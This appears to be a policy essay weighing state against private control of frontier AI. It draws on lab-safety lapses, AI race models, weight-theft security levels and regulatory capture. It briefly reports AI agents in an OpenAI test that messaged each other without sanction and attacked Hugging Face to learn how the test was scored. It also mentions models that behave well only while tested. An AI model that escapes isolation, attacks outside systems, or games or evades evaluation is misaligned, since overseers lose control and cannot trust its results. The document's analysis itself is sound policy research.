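In June 2014 a laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less protected rooms, wrongly believing the bacteria were dead, and may have exposed about 75 people. Staff had checked for growth after only 24 hours. They discovered the mistake because the test plates happened to stay in an incubator for another week. In July, government scientists clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Some of the virus was still alive, although an international agreement allows only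 two laboratories in the world to keep any.

In May 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax that was supposed to be dead for about a decade. Investigators eventually found that nearly 200 laboratories had received it. A private laboratory in Maryland discovered the error when it tested a sample and the bacteria grew.

Nobody fell ill in any of these cases. They resulted from ordinary mistakes that nobody had checked for, whereas the leaks of secret American hacking tools a few years later involved theft. The CDC had expertise in safety, as one of the two agencies that ran the national system for inspecting laboratories with dangerous pathogens, but this did not prevent the lapse.

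### What separates the good records from the bad

Naval Reactors and the AEC's weapons plants are the most informative comparison. Both belonged to the federal government, shared a parent agency for a long time, and used General Electric as a contractor. Ownership therefore cannot explain why Naval Reactors did so much better on safety. The other usual explanations do not clearly distinguish the two programs either.

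| Condition | Naval Reactors | AEC weapons plants | Soviet nuclear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Heavy, but staff reported small faults internally | Heavy | Almost total, even toward operators |
| Deadlines | Tight in the early years | Cold War production targets | Race for the bomb, then output targets |
| Outside inspection | Little for decades | Almost none | None that was independent |
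| Technical authority | One office for design, training and safety rules | Divided between a small agency and large contractors | Concentrated, but also responsible for output |
| Tenure at the top | Founder stayed 33 years | Commissioners had five-year terms | One minister for most of 1957–1986 |

Secrecy seems to do the most damage when it keeps information from the people who run the equipment. The Navy hid a great deal from the public, but it taught its operators how their reactors worked and collected reports of small faults. At Chernobyl, the operators did not know about a flaw the designers had already seen.

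Rickover also worked fast. He had a nuclear submarine at sea less than seven years after the Navy created his office, so a tight deadline need not ruin a program. His schedule included building a working prototype first, whereas the managers at Mayak met their deadline by putting off deciding what to do with the waste.

A long-serving leader whom nobody can remove may protect high standards or a bad design. Rickover stayed long enough to face the consequences of his early decisions, and he could resist admirals who wanted results sooner. But Efim Slavsky headed the ministry behind Mayak and the Chernobyl reactor design for nearly three decades, and he left office only after the Chernobyl disaster.

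The value of outside inspection is harder to judge from these cases. The Navy did well for decades with very little of it, but the Dugway shipments continued until an outsider ran a test. An inspector who depends on the operator for information is much less useful, as the aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing showed.

One advantage of the Navy's program is that its crews live a short distance from the reactor, and the people who design a bad one may have to answer to them. The ships also visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and a serious accident could close many of them to nuclear ships. The managers at Hanford and Mayak, by contrast, mostly exposed strangers to radiation, and those people could not complain because they did not know about the danger.

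### The limits of these comparisons

Governments tend to take on the most dangerous jobs, such as making plutonium for bombs, which no company has done at its own risk. The list of government accidents would therefore be long even if officials were very careful. A list for private industry is just as easy to compile. A gas leak at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, and a private utility owned the Fukushima reactors that melted down in 2011.

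People also tend to write about programs that went very well or very badly. Naval Reactors became famous for its safety record, so it may not show how safely governments usually run such programs. A fairer test would pick public programs before anyone knew how they had turned out. Nobody has such a list, partly because governments kept some failures secret, so a historian writing in 1975 could have counted Mayak as a success.

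Comparing the safety of public and private pathogen laboratories would require knowing how many dangerous samples each handled and how many mistakes each made, and these numbers are missing. Many laboratories have no duty to publish their mistakes, and a private company may have more reason than a federal agency not to disclose them. The American lapses show that public ownership does not ensure care, but not that companies would have done better.

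### Which conditions would hold for AI?

The Navy's habit of reporting small faults would be the easiest to copy. A national AI laboratory could record every case in which a model got around a restriction, misled its supervisors or used a tool without permission, and keep each report open until somebody fixed the cause. A private developer could do the same, and a licensing law could require it.

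Technical authority would be harder to obtain. Rickover recruited people while the technology was new and hardly any private employer wanted them. A government starting now would have to hire from companies that pay far more, or rely on them as contractors. If it relied on contractors, it could end up like the AEC, whose small staff supervised a much larger workforce that understood the work better.

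Nobody could train the operators of a frontier model as thoroughly as reactor operators. Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate in advance how a reactor will respond to most faults, and they can teach this to a 20-year-old sailor in a year. Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a frontier model. An operator could learn which behavior to watch for, but researchers could not give the full explanation of causes that Rickover demanded.

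Prototypes would help less with AI than they did in the Navy. A reactor works the same way on land as at sea, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. The Navy has also had decades to learn from designs that change slowly. The reactor in a Virginia-class submarine should run for 33 years without refuelling, whereas developers replace their leading models within months, so experience with one model may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

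AI failures would also be less independent than reactor failures. If a pump breaks on one submarine, the other reactors keep running while engineers look for the cause. If a company or government deploys a flawed model, thousands of copies may have the same flaw on the same day. Accident-free years of running those copies would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same number of accident-free reactor-years, because the copies would be closer to one test than to thousands of separate ones.

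Outside inspection depends on what the law requires, and a public laboratory could be harder to regulate than a private one. A regulator can close a private developer's service, and its customers can go elsewhere. If Konisky and Teodoro are right, a regulator would hesitate to do that to another part of the government, and the laboratory could ask the president or Congress for an exemption. Outside inspectors would need the power to stop a training run themselves, along with staff and funding that the laboratory's managers could not control. A president who had promised to build AGI before a rival would have strong reasons to refuse them that power.

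## Would state control reduce racing and theft?

A careful laboratory may still cut corners when a rival is about to overtake it, and its precautions do little good if someone steals its model and runs it elsewhere. Supporters of state custody think a government could help with both problems by ending the race between its own companies and guarding the weights as it guards military secrets.

### A model of the race

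*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

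A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when µ is small.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start at a safety level of 0.8, either can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by cutting its safety level by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.008 from the cut. It also loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team comes out ahead, and its rival has the same incentive to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of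 0.5, where the gain equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team does half as well on average as it would have if both had kept to full safety.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. Five teams would therefore settle at 0.2, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

More surprisingly, teams that know more take greater risks. If each of the two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of half its capability, so weak teams take large risks. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so its safety level is the lead divided by e. The average gap between two teams is one-third,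 which again makes the chance of disaster 67 percent.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

| Teams | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

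### From five companies to two states

In the model, a lone team would choose full safety because it has nobody to beat, but a national project would still have foreign rivals. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50 percent risk as two states with an enmity of 1. Those numbers are invented, but enmity is plausibly higher between states than between companies. A company that loses to a domestic rival loses money, whereas a government may regard defeat by a hostile state as the end of its independence. American developers already have Chinese rivals, so a merger would remove the milder rivalries and leave the harshest one.

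A merger could still help by lengthening the lead. In the model, when capabilities are public, doubling the leader's lead doubles its safety level, up to the maximum. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June. The model's teams automatically use their lead for safety, but a real project would have to choose to do so.

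The model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee safety, so a single unhurried project could still have a disaster. The model further assumes that the teams cannot agree to stop and that no regulator can hold them all to a minimum level of s. Hadshar and Davidson noted that such a minimum would have much of the same effect on the domestic race as a merger.

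### The Manhattan trap

Unlike the teams in the model, states can attack one another. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of Aschenbrenner and others who want a national project. They grant that superintelligence would decide wars, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then ask what such a government would do as its rival approached superintelligence.

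If China could spy on an American project, it could keep pace, and the American lead would disappear. If security kept its spies out, China might attack the data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, because an attack afterward would come too late. It might use a cyberattack or a limited strike that Beijing hoped would not start a wider war. Better security, which supporters list among the advantages of a national project, could therefore make war more likely.

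Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this problem and think none would work. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no one to race. The project might stay secret, but its buildings, power supply and purchases would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

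They conclude that the two states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs seem to be swapped, because the printed values would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that raced. The intended payoffs are presumably 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state that holds back.

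A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability p gets 10p on average from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p exceeds 1/9, so inspectors would not have to be very reliable. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed 1/2. A decisive advantage over every other country seems closer to 9 than to 2. Katzke and Futerman answer that the winner would also risk a war, loss of control of the system, and a takeover at home by whoever commanded it.

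Inspections would give each side more information about the other, which is dangerous in the race model. That result is compatible with using inspections to support a treaty, because teams in the model can use information only to decide how fast to race. Under a treaty, each side needs to know whether the other is racing at all, and inspectors could report that without revealing how capable the other side's models are.

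The trap is weaker if AI improves gradually, because other countries can keep up and there is less reason to attack anyone. Beijing would also have reason to fear a private data center that could disarm China, so part of the danger comes from the technology, whoever owns it. A national project adds to it with a declared purpose and a military chain of command. In the only close precedent, the Soviet Union stole American atomic secrets and built its own bomb, and neither country attacked the other's program. An AI race might be more volatile, because much of the hardware comes from Taiwan, which China claims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

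In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and lightly regulated private development. They expect a national project to lower the risk of misuse by outsiders from high to low, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but to raise the risk of war from medium to high. These ratings are judgments by two researchers who favor an international halt.

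### RAND's five security levels

Containing models starts with stopping people from stealing the weights. A thief with a copy can skip the training run and use the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts, identified 38 kinds of attack that could help steal weights, and estimated which attackers could carry them out. It then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

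| Level | Should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Good practice throughout the company, guarded data centers, outside reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of defense |
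| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Protections built into hardware, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It also judged that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. A company can hire guards and buy hardware, but it cannot easily find out which foreign agency is targeting it or what that agency can do. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made theft a priority.

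The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. The case for such limits is that a frontier model takes up terabytes, while the text it produces is tiny. If hardware capped the outflow at one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which would give defenders time to notice. Some experts thought the limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

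Level 5 security conflicts with running a business. RAND would keep the weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, and a company with millions of customers needs copies in use all day. A government project without customers could isolate its models completely. This is an advantage, but a law could require companies to do the same with models they have not yet released.

The leading American companies are still well short of the upper levels. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more." Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without seeing its internal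 systems. But Anthropic had itself said in August that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers, and that no frontier developer met that standard (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Two steps against theft would not require a change of owner. The companies have begun hiring from American intelligence agencies to deal with foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach the top security level.

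Guarding the weights would not stop every leak. A later RAND report covers the techniques behind the models, which are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this with millions of requests to American models. Guarding the weights would not prevent this. The government would have to screen customers better or stop selling access, and stopping sales would remove the wide access that opponents of a single project want to protect.

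### How well states keep secrets

The Manhattan Project had fences, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, nevertheless gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on information too. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely followed the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. Both men had permission to be at Los Alamos and acted out of conviction, so higher pay would not have stopped them.

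In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check files of about 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The files covered applicants' debts, foreign contacts and past drug use, which would help a spy service decide whom to bribe or blackmail. A breach at an ordinary administrative office is weak evidence about how well a weapons laboratory protects its secrets. But a national AI project would have to vet its researchers, and those files would also be worth stealing.

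The closest parallel to stolen weights is a hacking tool that the National Security Agency (NSA) developed and kept secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, along with others. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread, infecting 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The attack also disrupted hospitals across Britain, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea for it. Like a set of weights, the tool was a file that anyone with a copy could use and nobody could recall. But it was far smaller than a frontier model, which made it easier to steal unnoticed.

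States have also kept large secrets for decades. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German military codes during the Second World War, and the public did not learn about the codebreaking until the 1970s. Germany did not find out during the war, but the Soviet Union did, because John Cairncross, who worked there, was a Soviet spy.

### The companies' record

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned about its technology. The newsletter also reports that unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

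In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting program. It exposed a serious weakness, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds, because a company that invites outsiders to look for flaws will have more of them exposed than one that does not.

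AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, caused the worst known incident without a human thief. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of such agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

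RAND's levels rank human attackers trying to break in, so a laboratory could score well on them and still fail to contain its own agents. A government project would run similar agents and face the same problem, but it might respond differently after a failure. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from another organisation, work on its premises for six days and publish their findings, although it could remove confidential details. A classified project would find it much harder to allow such a review.

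### What a fair comparison would require

We cannot tell from these cases whether governments or companies keep secrets better, because nobody knows how many attacks each has faced or how many succeeded unnoticed. National security experts told RAND that most of the elaborate state operations they knew of had never become public. Some leaks stay hidden from the public for decades, as Hall's did until the 1990s. A company may also have to tell its customers about a breach that a spy agency would classify.

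A fair comparison would match files of similar value, size and usefulness to a foreign state, and count the years each one stayed secret as well as the leaks. It would also record how much the protection hindered work. If one laboratory has no leaks because its staff can hardly work, its record is weak evidence of how secure a laboratory could be while keeping pace with rivals.

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the same professional testers, given the same time and money for each target, tried to steal dummy weights from an AI company, a private defense contractor and a government laboratory. Some of the testers would pose as employees. The contractor would help separate the effect of ownership from that of government security rules, because it is private but already works under them. If it protected the weights as well as the government laboratory did, the case for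 taking over AI companies to prevent theft would be much weaker. The experiment would not account for the extra attacks that a declared national project would attract, because the testers would have a fixed budget.

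## How companies capture their regulators

Any agency that tests or licenses frontier models will depend on the developers for information, and probably for some of its staff. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the essay behind the idea of regulatory capture, George Stigler described regulation as something an industry obtains from government in exchange for political support. A government can give the industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return, the industry provides votes, campaign money and jobs for politicians' allies.

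In one test of his theory, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which varied widely. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where rail journeys were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. This fits his theory, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom, or whether a different limit would have been better for the public.

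### A stricter test

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a higher standard for showing capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that the policy departed from it in the industry's favor and that the industry intended this and did enough to cause it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. A weakly captured agency still does more good than harm, so the remedy is to repair it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the agency. Stigler mostly had in mind industries that use strict rules against their competitors, but an industry can also weaken the rules that bind it, which Carpenter calls *corrosive capture*.

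### How influence works

Companies influence officials mainly through expertise, jobs, drafting, money and a shared outlook. Expertise matters most when only the company knows how its product works, as aircraft certification shows.

The evidence is mixed on whether regulators favor companies that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be lower in quality. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because tough enforcement was a way to show their skill.

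Companies sometimes draft legislation. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill on bank trading. Money also buys at least access to congressional staff. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request said that the visitors were donors, senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend.

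Capture is hardest to prove when regulators share the industry's outlook, because companies don't need to bribe officials who already agree with them. The law professor James Kwak argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis had come to believe, like the bankers they supervised, that markets would control risk.

### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check some designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything. Until 2009, the FAA chose these employees at Boeing, and they reported to the agency. Under a new system, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 employees took part, supervised by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

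The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but investigators found no sign that they had told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and got the FAA's permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

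Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions and concealed information, and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department, however, found that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was generally effective.

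The case easily meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The FAA's own rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, yet it approved a plane in which one could. The third part is harder to establish, because an agency that a company has deceived does not necessarily serve that company. The clearest evidence that the FAA gave way to Boeing is that managers overruled several FAA engineers who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, which played no part in the crashes. The crashes do show that a regulator can approve a dangerous product without any corruption if only the manufacturer's employees understand the danger.

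This was also weak capture at most. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. The FAA was still worth having, and Congress chose to repair it. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve each of the company's representatives individually and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### What experts see in AI policy

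For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked which channels the AI industry was using to influence American policy. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Example in AI |
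|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Offering companies' own safety policies as the model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for laboratories and computing that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
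| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund friendly candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delays in bodies that write technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Large numbers of submissions to a standards agency |

These counts show in how many interviews an expert treated a channel as important, not how well the channel worked. The experts were not a random sample. Most did not think that American AI policy had been captured. They mainly feared corrosive capture, in which the industry gets weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

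Some of the experts worried that developers would shift legal duties onto the businesses that adapt their models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model of such a supply chain, in which weak rules aimed mainly at the adapting business can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules are especially prone to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. Metcalf expects captured rules to enrich those firms and shut out smaller developers, and considers existing proposals to prevent this inadequate. Metcalf's argument about the risk is sound, but it can't show that capture has happened. Metcalf also expects mainly the strict rules Stigler described, whereas the experts expected weak ones.

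Plenty of evidence shows that the industry is present where officials discuss AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set many of the testing standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that developers can also use their own evaluations and alignment methods to steer what regulators look at.

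Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call the situation an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list includes violations of antitrust and privacy law, which can be serious without involving a captured regulator. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, showing capture from an instance of lobbying or misleading publicity also requires identifying the policy it changed.

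### Who brings evidence to regulators

Anyone may comment on an American agency's draft rules. If companies had captured this process by knowing more than everyone else, we might expect their comments to contain the most evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), using 2,664 comments submitted to ten federal agencies in 40 AI proceedings. They used language models to extract every source each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared comments of equal length.

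Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws at more than three times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

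The researchers found no reliable difference between types of organisation in how often they cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so unusually often. Of 779 commenters, 38 made about 55 percent of these self-citations, and those 38 included advocacy groups and universities as well as companies.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators with information. But counting citations can miss a developer's most important advantage. A company that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, and nobody else can check the description. Officials may still value it. In a 2024 survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether any comment changed a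 rule, since many of the proceedings have not produced a rule.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

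Much of this resembles the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which has the same casualty and damage figures, the same 72-hour deadline, and verifiers hired by the developer. But there are important differences. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the leaked bill would not require evaluators to have a license, would override some state laws, and would require the government to prove the danger to a court before blocking a model. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary can issue an order first and defend it afterward.

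Hashim argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could use up Congress's willingness to act. He thought Anthropic had let its business interests override its safety concerns. Anthropic replied that the bill contained the proposals it had promoted openly since June, which it called "sensible policies". It later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

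Anthropic's draft is an attempt to influence the law, but it does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test. It is arguable whether requiring a court hearing would harm the public interest. A hearing would slow down an official who had found a real danger, but it would also restrain one who wanted to punish a company, which Anthropic had recent reasons to fear. Congress also has not adopted the draft. The revised FRONTIER Act announced in November has no binding federal safety standards, which suits developers, but it leaves stronger state laws in place, which Anthropic's draft would not. There is no public evidence that any company caused either change.

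### Lobbying and election spending

Developers now spend far more on politics than they did when Wei and colleagues held their interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 percent of them. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending less than $300,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. In 2025 each reported about $3 million, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $26 million.

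Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

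AI companies therefore do not form a single bloc, though the larger sum backed fewer rules. Election money can also influence legislation without changing any votes. A legislator who has seen a fund attack a colleague may quietly drop a bill before introducing it, and nobody can count such bills afterward.

### Would state ownership help?

If the state owned a developer outright, no private shareholder would profit from weak rules and the company could not finance candidates. But its contractors could still gain from weak rules, and officials may have their own reasons to protect an industry they promote, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

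Partial ownership gives the Treasury a stake alongside private shareholders. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so if a safety delay reduced a company's taxable profit by $1 billion, the Treasury would lose $210 million. If the government also held a 5 percent stake, such as OpenAI has discussed offering, it would lose about $250 million in total, including its share of the lost after-tax profit. With half the shares, it would lose about $605 million. A small stake would therefore add little to the government's financial interest, at least once a company makes steady profits. But voters and politicians can watch a share price every day, and they don't notice tax revenue lost to a product delay.

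Offshore drilling shows the risk of having a regulator earn money from the industry it regulates. The Minerals Management Service policed the safety of American offshore oil rigs and collected the government's royalties from them. In April 2010, the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded, killing 11 workers. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post on the case, reports that agency staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies, and that inspection reports had been a formality. The Obama administration replaced the agency with three new ones, separating safety from revenue collection.

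A government that owned AI shares could similarly keep the fund that holds them separate from the safety agency. Separation would help less if one president could dismiss the heads of both, which *Trump v. Slaughter* may allow. A clear safety mission also doesn't guarantee that an agency will resist capture. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, long before the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

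### The charge of capture as a weapon

Companies can also use accusations of capture to discredit rules they dislike. The sociologist Laura Adler showed in 2021 that in Boston, the claim that taxi owners had captured their regulator helped to justify deregulating the whole trade when ride-hailing firms arrived. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture in AI regulation, including those made by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

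The R Street Institute uses a more careful version, the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. In the story behind the name, Baptists supported a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competition. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory is useful because it doesn't require the advocates to be insincere. But it does require companies that support the same rules for commercial gain, and in Washington the leading developers have mostly proposed weaker rules than the safety advocates want.

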